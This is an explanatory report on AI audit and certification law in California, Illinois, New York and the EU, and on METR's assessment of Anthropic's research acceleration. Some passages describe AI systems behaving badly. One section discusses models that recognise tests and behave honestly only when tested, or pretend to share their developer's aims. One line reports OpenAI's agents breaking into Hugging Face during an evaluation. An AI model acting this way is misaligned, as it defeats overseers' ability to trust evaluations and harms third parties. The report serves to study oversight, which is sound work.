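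The final law does not include the certificate. An IVO could still write a statement that fits this report's definition of one, but it would have no special status under the law. The law also doesn't require any company to hire an IVO. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Senator McNerney's office, but there can be no IVOs until the agency has set its criteria and chosen the first ones.

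Each IVO must report every year to the agency and the legislature. The report covers the IVO's standards, methods, funding and governance, and the IVO may redact trade secrets and security-sensitive details. The report does not have to include the IVO's findings on any system. A member of the public could therefore learn how an IVO tests models without learning that a particular model had failed.

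The groups that would have sat on the commission also lost their seats. The agency must convene working groups that include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. It consults consumer, labour and civil society organisations "as appropriate", so a patients' group might be consulted but would have no vote.

The remaining legal effect is that, in a lawsuit over harm from an AI system, an audit that followed one of the state's identified standards is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. A good audit of a triage assistant could help the vendor defend itself, but a patient could also use a bad one as evidence. Because the law doesn't require audits, that risk may discourage some vendors from commissioning one they might fail.

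### AB 1405: a registry for auditors

Newsom signed a companion law, AB 1405, on the same day. SB 813 lets the state recognise particularly capable reviewers, while AB 1405 sets minimum rules for anyone who sells certain AI audits. From 1 January 2029, anyone who offers or conducts a "covered AI audit" in California must be registered with the Government Operations Agency, according to the text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026).

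The definition covers only audits that assess the internal controls, processes or systems a company needs to comply with state law. A laboratory that only measured how often the triage assistant missed heart attacks would probably not need to register, because it would be testing accuracy rather than legal compliance.

Registration is also not a licence that auditors earn by passing an exam. They pay a fee, list their qualifications and describe the standards they use, and the state declares that it does not endorse them. The stronger rules concern conduct:

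- An auditor may not evaluate a system or control that it materially designed, built or operated for the client.
- It may not assign someone who had material responsibility for the subject of the audit as the client's employee in the previous 12 months.
- An individual auditor may not seek or accept a job with the client during the audit.
- The auditor may take reasonable payment from the client.

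An earlier version of the law would also have barred auditors from joining a client for 12 months after an audit. The law as signed has no such bar, so an auditor could start discussing a job with a client days after finishing an audit report. Licensed accountants who meet certain conditions can follow their own profession's independence rules instead.

AB 1405 requires the audit report to describe its limitations, including any matters the auditor did not assess and any material gaps in evidence or access. If a company withheld training records, for example, the auditor would have to record the gap. This rule is useful, but the client is the only party the auditor has to give the report to, and the bill does not require anyone to publish it. People can report an auditor's misconduct through the agency's website. The agency can then remove the auditor from the registry, after giving it notice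 and a chance to fix or contest the problem, and can refer the case to the Attorney General.

California built this system before it required much auditing. In a letter about AB 1405, the Chamber of Commerce and three technology trade groups described the AI auditing profession as "virtually non-existent". The Assembly committee inferred that the main obstacle to compulsory audits was the lack of rules about who could perform them. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology told CIO Dive that she expects the new framework to be a first step towards more "required or expected audits". That seems plausible, but opponents of an audit requirement can also ask legislators to wait until the registry is running.

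### SB 53 and California's first compulsory AI audits

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), which Governor Newsom approved in September 2025, has regulated frontier developers since 1 January 2026. It covers companies that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations, and it places the most extensive duties on those whose annual revenue, including that of their affiliates, exceeds $500 million.

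These large developers must publish and follow a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. When they release a new frontier model, they must publish a report summarising their risk assessments. They must also send the state's emergency services office summaries of the risks from models they use internally, and report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. The Attorney General can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

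SB 53 requires developers to disclose outside review but not to obtain it, so a developer that used no outside evaluators could comply by saying so. A developer's safety framework must describe how the developer uses third parties to assess risk, and its transparency report must include the extent to which outside evaluators were involved.

An earlier draft of the bill would have required large developers to hire an independent auditor every year to check whether they followed their own safety protocols, and the Attorney General would have received the results. Legislators removed that clause before the bill passed. Without an auditor, the state would mostly be checking one set of company documents against another. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, defends the general approach of letting companies design their safety practices while public bodies check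 their claims, but concludes that California needs to strengthen evaluation and assessment.

According to the Assembly committee, California had not enacted any independent audit requirement for AI by July 2026, although several bills had included one. It enacted its first on 10 September, when Newsom signed SB 1119, a day after he signed SB 813. Legislators named SB 1119 Adam's Law after Adam Raine, a teenager who died by suicide in 2025 after conversations with ChatGPT. His parents have sued OpenAI, which publicly supported the bill, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Newsom signs bills that aim to make social media, AI chatbots safer* (2026).

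California's law covers companion chatbots, which can sustain a relationship with a user and meet social needs. It excludes customer service bots and certain research and workplace tools, according to the National Law Review's *California Enacts Companion Chatbot Child Safety Requirements* (2026). Operators that allow child users must assess risks before they release a new or substantially modified chatbot. They must also submit to independent child safety audits. Mondaq's *California Signs Nation-Leading AI Chatbot And Social Media Laws* (2026) calls this audit requirement the first in the country and warns of "significant civil liability" for companies that do not comply.

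The lead auditor signs the report under penalty of perjury, according to CalMatters. An auditor who knowingly certified a false result could face a criminal charge. No evaluator has disclosed such a risk in its agreements with OpenAI or Anthropic. The bill's July version also required the Attorney General to set professional standards for these auditors. The Attorney General can request a report for cause but must keep it confidential, so parents may not learn what the auditor found. The audits do not have to wait for the 2029 registry, because AB 1405 does not delay audits that an earlier law requires.

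Under Adam's Law, auditors check a specific product against public rules. For instance, a child's account must limit use to two hours a day by default, and an auditor can test whether it does. Under SB 53, frontier developers write much of their own standard, which would make a compulsory audit harder to interpret.

### Illinois and New York

The Illinois legislature passed SB 315 in May 2026, with public support from OpenAI and Anthropic. The law requires large-model developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to hire an independent auditor every year, beginning in 2028. It also copies much of California's SB 53, including the duty to publish and follow a safety framework.

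The auditor must follow generally accepted auditing standards and gets access to all materials reasonably necessary for the work. A lead auditor signs the report, which must identify the auditor's methods, staff and conflicts of interest, describe material departures from the law and assess the developer's internal controls. The state's Attorney General and its emergency management and homeland security agency can read the full report, while the developer gives the public a high-level summary.

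The audit would fill a gap in OpenAI's four November agreements, none of which includes a check on whether the company keeps its own safety commitments. But the audit tests whether a developer complies with a framework that the developer itself wrote. If that framework allowed the developer to release a model after a single weak test for biological risks, an auditor might still find that the developer had complied. The report could more easily show that a developer had broken a commitment than that the commitment was inadequate. A summary from the developer may also omit the details readers would need to tell which of these problems it had.

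According to the Assembly committee's July analysis, Governor Pritzker intended to sign SB 315. By November, Ziosi and her colleagues counted Illinois and New York among the states with frameworks inspired by SB 53.

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It covers similar companies to SB 53 and also requires a published safety framework, but it gives developers only 72 hours to report serious safety incidents. It creates an office in the Department of Financial Services to receive information and oversee developers. Penalties reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The act does not require an outside audit, so the office will rely on developers to produce most of the evidence.

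### Proposals in Congress

No federal law requires independent review of frontier models. The most detailed proposal is the Great American AI Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released as a discussion draft in June 2026. Under the draft, according to the Assembly committee's analysis, a federal centre would license independent verification organisations (IVOs), and large frontier developers would have to retain one for verification twice a year. The IVO would see unredacted documents, interview staff, and assess whether the developer's safety framework was adequate and whether the developer followed it.

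That last power addresses the main weakness of the Illinois audit, which is that an auditor could pass a company for keeping a weak promise. A federal IVO could object to the promise itself. The federal centre could also discipline a careless IVO or refer a developer to the Attorney General. But the proposal is only a discussion draft and has no legal force.

The FRONTIER Act, a separate federal bill, places no duty on developers unless it becomes law, so it does not yet change the position of a hospital or an evaluator. The White House Accord offers only a voluntary promise of outside assessment. CIO Dive reports that OpenAI would prefer Congress to require independent technical assessments nationwide, and that it calls California's laws a step in the right direction.

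### When the EU requires an outside certifier

The EU's AI Act regulates systems according to their use. Before a high-risk system is released, its provider, the company that develops it and puts it on the market under its own name, must carry out a conformity assessment. This checks the system against the act's requirements, including those for data quality, human oversight, accuracy and cybersecurity. The provider can sometimes do the check itself, but in other cases it needs a notified body, an organisation that a member state has designated to certify products.

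The choice depends on the following steps:

1. *Does EU product law already require an outside assessment?* An AI system is high-risk if it is a product that needs third-party assessment under certain EU laws, such as those on medical devices or lifts, or a safety component of one. The provider follows the existing procedure for that product, and the notified body also checks the AI Act's requirements.
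2. *Does the system have a listed high-risk use?* Annex III of the act lists uses in areas including biometrics, education, employment, essential services and policing. A provider can claim an exemption if the system does only minor work, such as a narrow procedural task, and poses no significant risk. The provider makes and documents this judgement itself. The exemption is never available if the system profiles people.
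3. *Is the listed use biometric?* A provider of, say, a remote face recognition system may assess it alone only if it has fully applied official technical standards or specifications that cover the requirements. If those do not exist, or the provider has applied only part of them, it needs a notified body. For police and immigration uses, a public authority takes that role.
4. *Does the system have any other listed use?* The provider assesses it alone. Hiring software and exam-marking systems usually take this route, unless product law separately requires a notified body.

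A provider that assesses itself checks its quality management system, compares the technical documentation with the act's requirements and confirms that its design process matches that documentation. It then signs an EU declaration of conformity and adds the CE mark. In ISO/IEC's terms, this is a first-party declaration. No outsider has to approve the system before it goes on sale, though regulators can investigate afterwards.

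A notified body has much more power. It examines the provider's quality system and documents, can inspect training and test data, and can run its own tests if the provider's are inadequate. It may get access to the trained model once it has exhausted other reasonable ways to verify compliance. It must be independent of the provider and may not have helped design the system. If it is satisfied, it issues a certificate that lasts at most four years for Annex III systems or five for regulated products, and it can suspend or withdraw that certificate. Where the act requires a certificate, the provider cannot lawfully put a system on the market without a valid one, and none of the developer agreements of 2026 gives an evaluator the power to block a system in this way.

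A substantial modification requires a new assessment, whichever route the provider used. Changes that the provider planned and assessed at the start do not count as substantial modifications. A vendor that replaced the model behind its triage assistant without planning for it would probably need a new assessment.

The public can see only part of the evidence. Providers must register most Annex III systems in an EU database, with a copy of the declaration of conformity and any notified body's certificate, but the technical file stays confidential. Providers that breach their duties can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, though for smaller companies the limit is the lower of the two.

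The Digital Omnibus, an EU amending law from July 2026, postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for systems with a use listed in Annex III and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. A system already on the market when the duties take effect is generally exempt until its design changes significantly. The delay gives standards bodies and certifiers time to prepare, but systems released in the meantime may avoid the assessment for years.

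### The EU code for general-purpose models

A separate part of the AI Act covers general-purpose models, including frontier models. Its requirements took effect in August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to fine developers a year later. A model poses "systemic risk" by default if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of the threshold in SB 53. The developer of such a model must test it, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect it against theft. The act does not require a notified body to certify the model.

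Developers can show compliance with the EU AI Act by following the *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, which independent experts drafted for the European Commission in 2025. The code is voluntary, but developers that don't sign it must still show compliance by other means. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta declined.

The safety chapter calls for signatories to test a model themselves and also have qualified independent external evaluators test it. Evaluators need expertise in the risk, technical skill in testing models and adequate information security. A signatory can skip outside evaluation in two cases. It can do so for a particular risk if its model is "similarly safe or safer" than a comparable model that has already been through a full assessment. It can also do so if it looked early for qualified evaluators, for example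 through a public call open for 20 working days, and could not find any.

Each exception has a sensible purpose. Repeating an expensive biological test on a slightly smaller version of an assessed model may reveal nothing new, and a shortage of specialists could delay a harmless release. But under the first exception, the developer is the first to judge whether its new model is similar enough. If it has missed a new capability, it may also miss the reason to call in an outsider. Under the second, the signatory must allow for the added uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable, but it still makes that decision itself.

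Signatories that use an exception have to justify it to the Commission's AI Office, which also receives any available reports from external evaluators. The public may see only a summary. Signatories promise that after release they will give some independent evaluators free access to the most capable version of the model, to a version with few safeguards and to any available chains of thought. They also promise not to retaliate against evaluators who follow agreed rules on conduct and disclosure. These terms are better than those in many private contracts, but under the code an evaluator who finds a danger can't withdraw the model from sale.

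### What each law requires

| Law | Who has to comply | Is outside review compulsory? | What becomes public | When it applies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 813 | Reviewers that seek IVO status | No | Criteria for IVOs; no duty to publish findings | 1 January 2027, with criteria due by 2028 |
| California AB 1405 | Auditors of compliance with state law | No, but an auditor has to register | Information about auditors | Registration from 1 January 2029 |
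| California SB 53 | Frontier developers | No | Safety frameworks and reports on new models | Since 1 January 2026 |
| California SB 1119 | Operators of companion chatbots that allow children | Yes | The Attorney General keeps audit reports confidential | Signed 10 September 2026 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Frontier developers with revenue above $500 million | Yes, every year | A high-level summary | Audits from 2028 |
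| New York RAISE Act | Large frontier developers | No | Safety frameworks | 1 January 2027 |
| EU high-risk rules | Providers of high-risk systems | For many regulated products and some biometric systems | Declarations and certificates for most Annex III systems | December 2027 or August 2028 |
| EU code of practice | Developers that sign it | Yes, with two exceptions | Summaries, where necessary | Since August 2025 |

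### The triage assistant in Europe and California

Suppose the hospital group is in Germany. The software vendor is the provider, the hospital is a deployer, and the company behind the underlying model has its own duties. The assistant is high-risk because Annex III of the EU AI Act lists "emergency healthcare patient triage systems". The vendor probably couldn't avoid that classification by arguing that the assistant only prepares a decision for the nurse, because the assistant evaluates a person's health from personal data, which counts as profiling.

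If only Annex III applied, the vendor could do its own assessment of the assistant. But software that proposes how urgently an individual patient needs treatment is very likely also a medical device. Under EU device law, software that informs diagnosis or treatment is at least class IIa, which requires review by a notified body. It is in a higher class if a wrong decision could cause serious harm or death, as a missed heart attack clearly could. The vendor therefore needs an outside certifier before it can sell the assistant.

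The medical assistant already needs a notified body's assessment, because the postponement of the AI Act did not affect the medical device rules. When the AI Act's rules for products apply in August 2028, the same assessment is due to cover those requirements too. In December 2025 the Commission proposed separate changes to how both laws treat medical software, so a vendor planning for 2028 would need to check whether they had passed. The notified body would examine the assistant for its intended medical use, but would not certify the underlying frontier model for other uses.

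None of California's AI laws would require the same hospital or vendor to hire an outside reviewer. Under SB 53, they could read the model developer's framework and release report. Adam's Law does not apply because the assistant is not a companion. The vendor could volunteer for an assessment by an IVO once California has designated one. From 2029, an auditor checking the vendor's compliance with state law would have to register. Federal medical device law might still require clearance from the Food and Drug Administration, depending on what the assistant does and how far the nurse can check its reasoning.

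The patient's legal position would also differ from the one in SB 813's first draft. If the assistant had a good audit but still missed her heart attack, she could sue the vendor, and the court would weigh the audit with everything else. If the vendor had never commissioned an audit, SB 813 would not make it liable for that alone, and she would need other evidence of what went wrong.

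## What must an audit see and test before it can support a certificate?

How much auditors need to see depends on what they want to certify. They need a good set of test cases to certify how often a medical triage assistant misses a heart attack. To certify that the model's developer would notice and fix a dangerous fault, they need evidence about the developer, which they can't get by questioning the model. The notified body that certifies a triage assistant in Europe can demand evidence from the vendor, but most reviewers of frontier models see only what the developer agrees to show them.

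### What each level of access can support

An auditor who can only send requests to the finished model and study its responses can still prove that a fault exists. If the model explains how to make a nerve agent, no document from the developer can disprove that capability. The auditor can also estimate an error rate, provided that the test cases resemble those that arise in actual use. But failing to elicit a capability is weak evidence that the model lacks it, because a different prompt, better tools or more computing time might bring it out.

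Tests on a finished model can also miss a safeguard that fails for only some users. Anthropic runs classifiers, filters meant to stop its models from helping anyone build a biological weapon. In August 2026 it disclosed that these filters had not run on 133 million chats with contractors over eleven months, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. A tester with an ordinary account could have sent dangerous requests the whole time without discovering the gap. An auditor would have needed records of which chats the filters ran on.

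A model's internal versions and training records let an auditor examine how it came to behave as it does. The auditor can compare versions from before and after safety training, look for test questions in the training data, and see whether the developer already uses a more capable model than the one it sells. This evidence can support a claim about the model's development, such as that the developer never trained it on the test it passed. The auditor would need other evidence to tell whether anyone at the company acted on a bad result.

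To support claims about a company's conduct, for example that it delays a release when its monitoring fails, an auditor needs interviews with staff and records of decisions. An engineer whose manager is in the room may describe the official procedure instead of what the team does. In October, METR proposed that developers allow private staff interviews, Reuters reported.

Brundage and colleagues use the term "abstraction error" for drawing a conclusion about a whole system or company from a test of one part. They want auditors to examine software, computing hardware and governance together, and to cover four kinds of risk: deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour, theft of models or data, and social effects such as addiction to AI. A certificate for the triage assistant could be much narrower. The broad audit is needed when the certificate covers the underlying frontier model, which the developer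 may also use internally for very different work.

### The four AI Assurance Levels

Two audits can reach the same conclusion from very different amounts of evidence. Brundage and colleagues propose AI Assurance Levels (AALs) so readers can tell how much confidence an audit deserves.

| Level | Scope and access | Confidence | Recommended for |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Mainly the properties of a particular system; the auditor relies heavily on information from the company | Limited, because much of the evidence is taken on trust | Frontier AI generally, as a starting point |
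| AAL-2 | Risks across the company as well; more non-public information and less reliance on the company's statements | Higher | The most advanced developers, as a near-term goal |
| AAL-3 | The full range of relevant systems, processes and risks, with fewer assumptions | Higher again | Nobody yet, because it is not feasible |
| AAL-4 | The same broad range, with evidence that can expose a dishonest company | Enough to rule out significant deception by the company | Nobody yet, because it is not feasible |

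The main difference between the levels is how much the auditor has to trust the company. Suppose a developer removes the worst transcripts of a model's work without saying so and hands over the rest. An auditor at AAL-1 might never find out, but one at AAL-4 would need a way to verify that the set was complete. The technology to do this across a whole AI company does not exist yet. Brundage and colleagues want companies, governments and philanthropists to fund research and early pilots.

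They recommend that audits at every level be ongoing, with periodic deep assessments of things that change slowly, such as a company's safety culture, and automated monitoring of things that can change daily, such as how a model responds to requests. To protect secrets, a developer could show the most sensitive material to a few members of the audit team on its premises, or let an AI system summarise documents that nobody outside the company may read. The second option seems riskier because the auditor would have to check the summariser.

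AEF-1, the AI Evaluator Forum standard that Transluce is using in its OpenAI pilot, sets minimum terms for an outside evaluator's access, independence and transparency. A model could do badly in an evaluation that met AEF-1, and the evaluation could still be too shallow to support the claim on a certificate. An auditor therefore needs AEF-1 or something like it to set the terms of the work, an assurance level to describe its depth, and a separate safety standard to define a pass.

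### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR's work at Anthropic in autumn 2026 is probably the best public example of what deep access adds to an audit. METR wanted to know whether AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. If a company's models help it build better models, dangerous capabilities could arrive faster than reviewers can test for them. The findings appeared on 5 November in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

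METR's assessment of Anthropic ran from 12 August to 29 October and took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR held about 15 interviews, with an agreed scope that was wide but excluded particularly sensitive topics. According to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, it also received a great deal of data, including test scores for unreleased models, figures on training compute and efficiency, headcount, staff surveys, spending on AI agents, and internal documents about research that models had done on their own.

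In a small number of cases, Anthropic withheld information from METR that it considered too sensitive. Two Anthropic researchers, who METR thinks knew more about this subject than anyone else there, collected data and did some of the analysis. Brinsa (2026) points out in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that METR also worked only from records and interviews, and neither requested nor received access to try the unreleased models. METR therefore learned a lot about how quickly Anthropic was progressing but could not have certified how any of those models behaved.

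METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Most of the team shared this view. The main evidence METR could publish comes from the AECI, Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmark results into one score. METR estimated how fast the scores rose before and after October 2025, then divided the later rate by the earlier one.

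| Basis of the estimate | Recent speed compared with the earlier rate |
|---|---|
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would not surprise METR |
| AECI, main analysis | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| AECI, with other analytical choices | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Analysis that includes models from all developers | 1.4 times |

The main result is less certain than its confidence interval suggests. The interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not the uncertainty from choosing which models to compare. METR could also make different assumptions about how difficulty varies between tasks, and most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well. If the figure were 1.1 times, there would be hardly any acceleration.

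The ratio also depends as much on the earlier rate as on the recent one. If scores rose by 10 points a year before October 2025 and by 19 points a year afterwards, the ratio is 1.9. If Anthropic's real progress in the earlier period was 13 points a year, the ratio falls to about 1.5. METR thinks Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, which would help explain why the estimate drops to 1.4 when other developers are included. METR also suggests that Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do.

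Access to unreleased models clearly affected METR's estimate of Anthropic's acceleration. Anthropic had reported 1.7 times in the system card for its Haiku 5.5 model, and METR's figure is higher because it includes newer internal models, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). Thezvi notes that someone looking only at public models could argue that Anthropic had made one jump, with Mythos, and otherwise kept to its old pace. That argument is harder to sustain when the internal models are included.

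METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It guesses that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration, but calls this figure substantially uncertain, and Anthropic's staff did not agree on how much AI contributed. On the simplest reading of the 80% figure, a company working at twice its old pace would work at 1.2 times its old pace without AI's contribution.

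In informal Slack polls, employees estimated that the best internal model made them about 12 times as productive. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence. Even if the employees were right, the company would not necessarily progress 12 times as fast. For example, if a researcher spends half of a project writing code and the other half waiting for a model to train, AI that makes only the coding 12 times faster would make the whole project about 1.8 times faster.

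METR also looked for bottlenecks that might slow progress within the next 12 months, such as a shortage of data or computing power, and found no convincing evidence of any. Its view changed several times as it received more detailed information, so it isn't confident about this either. The assessment gives good reason to think that Anthropic had sped up, but if a certificate depended on whether Anthropic had passed a limit of exactly two, the assessment would be far too imprecise to settle it.

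Anthropic also dropped a planned check midway through, before METR had reached a conclusion. The check covered how Anthropic divided its computing power between safety and capabilities. Without it, METR's other data could not support a certificate that Anthropic was giving safety a promised share of its computing power.

### What Anthropic said in August

Anthropic had published its own account on 14 August, in a risk report covering the period up to 15 July. In the public version, Anthropic acknowledged that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2", as Brinsa quotes it. In the private version, which METR read, the central estimate of the speedup was just below a factor of two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

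The August and November figures measure somewhat different things. In August, Anthropic compared the speed of its research with how fast it would go without AI, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026). METR's headline estimate in November compares Anthropic's progress with its own earlier progress, and some of that change had causes other than AI. So METR's "about twice" doesn't prove that the August statement was false.

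In its second report of 5 November, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but thought those models had plausibly crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold. According to Brinsa, METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the leading indicators in the private report, and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more than "less than two". ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that METR found the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring".

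METR has the stronger argument. Anthropic's public sentence was defensible because its central estimate was below two, but no reader could have guessed how close to two the estimate was, or that Anthropic thought it might already have passed two. Ajeya Cotra, who also works at METR, went further than the review: to her, the assessment and Anthropic's safety policy suggested that Anthropic had already crossed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration".

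An auditor can also accept a developer's conclusion but reject the evidence for it. METR (2026) did this in May when it reviewed the same section of Anthropic's February risk report. Anthropic had argued, partly from a staff survey, that the risk of catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research was very low. METR criticised the survey's sample size, questions and framing, and found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no".

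METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if it had relied on Anthropic's evidence alone. It agreed because of other evidence, including its own evaluations of the model. A certificate that recorded only METR's agreement would have omitted the most useful finding of the review, that Anthropic's evidence didn't support its conclusion.

### What the redactions removed

METR gave Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages on the acceleration. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. This right was much broader than Anthropic's right under the October terms for METR's six embedded employees. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who oversees its responsible scaling policy, described the assessment as separate from the embedded evaluator programme.

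METR could still publish its main conclusions, disclose that Anthropic had made redactions, and identify which findings depended on the redacted material. It also listed important evidence it had seen but could not describe, which, according to Bot Mutiny, included key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Readers can therefore debate the benchmark trend but can't properly check why METR attributes about 80% of the acceleration to AI or why it found no serious bottleneck. Those two findings matter most for judging whether progress will accelerate further.

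Anthropic told METR that the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". McCandlish accepted that they made METR's work harder to check. He argued that publishing exactly what drove the speedup would harm Anthropic commercially and show competitors how to achieve it, worsening the risks that worry METR. He thought Anthropic had made the right decision, though it was still weighing the arguments for and against. METR reported Anthropic's reason without endorsing it, and acknowledged that its willingness to criticise redactions could affect its future access to companies.

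Anthropic's argument is a good reason to keep a training method out of a public report, but a weaker reason to withhold the evidence from a regulator or a second auditor who has signed a confidentiality agreement. Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors send full reports to company boards and, in some cases, to regulators, and give the public a summary or a redacted version. Thezvi wants Congress to obtain METR's full report, by subpoena if necessary.

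Anthropic compares its embedded evaluators with the examiners whom regulators place inside the largest banks, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026). But a bank examiner works for a public authority, which can check the examiner's judgement against the bank's records. A hospital group that received a certificate based on METR's redacted report would have to trust METR. That trust might well be reasonable, but the hospital group could not hire anyone to re-examine the evidence.

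### When tests stop being informative

Deeper access does not help much if the tests no longer work. Tests often saturate, meaning that models do so well on them that the tests can't distinguish a capable model from a more capable one. Anthropic's best task-based evaluations for automated research had saturated by August, according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). The company still rated the risk as low, but with noticeably less confidence. An auditor can't use a saturated test to certify that a model is below a dangerous level of capability, because a model just under that level and one far above it could get the same score.

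The AECI combines many benchmarks, which helps, but METR notes that these are saturating too. It also covers tasks whose results are easy to check, and a model that gets much better at those may have improved less at deciding which experiments are worth running. The index may therefore overstate real progress, although METR has also seen signs that it sometimes understates the effects of new models outside the tests.

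A harder problem arises when a model recognises a test and behaves differently. Suppose a tester gives a model 3,000 chances to deceive its user and sees no deception. If the scenarios are representative, the 95% upper limit on the true rate is about one in 1,000. Now suppose the model recognised 90% of the scenarios as tests and behaved honestly in them because of that. Only the other 300 are evidence of its normal behaviour, so the upper limit rises to about one in 100. The tester usually doesn't know how many scenarios the model recognised, and so can't reliably make this correction.

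To solve this, the tester needs scenarios that look like ordinary work, records of how the model behaves in real use, and whatever reasoning the developer can show. Running more of the same scenarios would not be enough. Anthropic expects outside evaluators to be able to spot when an evaluation has failed, for instance because a model was only pretending to share its developer's aims. If an auditor can't rule that out, the certificate should state only that the model behaved well under test.

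### When a certificate should expire

In its review of Anthropic's August report, METR agreed on 5 November that the models of 15 July posed a low risk, but Anthropic had already trained two newer ones by then. Anthropic finished training an internal model called Model 2 in July, Model 3 in August or September, and Model 4 in September or October, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR's conclusion could therefore be correct but give readers little information about the most capable model inside the company.

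Brundage and colleagues, who proposed live certification, warn that some audit conclusions may become misleading within days or weeks. An auditor should therefore record when the evidence was gathered as well as when the certificate was issued. METR did something similar in its Frontier Risk Report, which gives an assessment window of 16 February to 16 March 2026.

A developer might reasonably object that a full audit after every small update would be expensive and pointless. One answer is to define in advance which later models a finding covers. Anthropic tried this in 2025, arguing that its assessment of sabotage risk from Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 also applied to future models within a specified scope (METR, *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, 2025). For a certificate, the auditor should set that scope and be able to check whether a new model falls inside it.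 Otherwise the developer could extend its own certificate by deciding that nothing important had changed.

Brundage and colleagues name new releases and serious incidents as reasons for an extra review. The failures at Anthropic and the limits of testing suggest several more. A new review should follow when:

- the developer or vendor replaces the model, retrains it or gives it significantly better tools;
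- somebody removes or weakens a safeguard, or discovers that it was not running where the auditor thought it was;
- the system gets new users, a new purpose or permission to act with less human supervision;
- a serious incident or near miss shows a kind of failure that the audit did not consider;
- a test behind the certificate saturates, leaks into training data or turns out to be one that the model can recognise;
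- the developer corrects evidence that the auditor relied on;
- the certificate reaches a fixed end date, even if nobody has reported a change.

How much of the review needs repeating depends on what changed. If the triage vendor changes only the colour of a button, a short check is enough. If it moves to a new model, the laboratory should rerun the heart attack cases, because a model that is better on average may still miss patients whom the old one caught. If the hospital lets the assistant reorder the waiting list without a nurse, the old error rate may still be accurate, but it no longer shows how often patients would be harmed, because no nurse is there to catch the errors.

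The fixed end date matters because the other triggers depend on someone noticing and reporting a change. The hospital may not know that the developer has updated the model behind the vendor's assistant, and the vendor may not know exactly what changed. A workable certificate would require the developer to tell the vendor, and the vendor to tell the auditor, before the new version is used in patient care.

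## Whose consent does a deployment need?

A developer, a vendor, an auditor and a hospital could agree on every term of a certificate, including who must report updates and when, without consulting any patients. The patients would still bear the risk of the triage assistant's mistakes.

"Consent" can mean three things here. Access consent is the developer's permission for a reviewer to examine its systems and records and speak to its staff. Publication consent is the developer's permission for a reviewer to publish findings. Affected-party consent is agreement to the deployment by the people who bear its risks, given directly or through representatives.

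A contract between a developer and a reviewer can fully settle access and publication, because the developer can sign it. METR's October terms with Anthropic are fairly generous, giving METR access close to an employee's and a right to publish without approval. But nobody else is a party to those terms or had to consent to them, and the people at risk from a deployment may not even be customers. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI's evaluation harmed a company that had not agreed to take part.

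The permissions also depend on one another. If a developer removes evidence about a risk from a public report, the report's readers cannot give informed consent to that risk.

### The Royal Free and DeepMind

In a British hospital case, two organisations agreed terms and left out the people affected. On 30 September 2015 the Royal Free, a National Health Service trust that manages a London hospital, signed an agreement with Google UK Limited, an affiliate of the AI company DeepMind. Inside Privacy's *UK Hospital DeepMind Trial Failed to Comply with UK Data Protection Law* reports that DeepMind would process about 1.6 million partial patient records under the agreement. The records contained identifiable information about people who had come for treatment in the previous five years. Tom's Hardware's *Royal Free, DeepMind Patient Data Sharing Deal Violated UK's Data Protection Law* describes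 a five-year deal.

DeepMind and the hospital's clinicians had a good purpose. They were building Streams, an app that checks test results for signs of acute kidney injury, a sudden loss of kidney function. When it finds a problem, it sends an alert and the patient's relevant history to the right clinician's phone. In DeepMind's response to the case, *The Information Commissioner, the Royal Free, and what we've learned*, Suleyman and King (2017) pointed out that people die preventably in UK hospitals every day because nobody acts on such warning signs in time.

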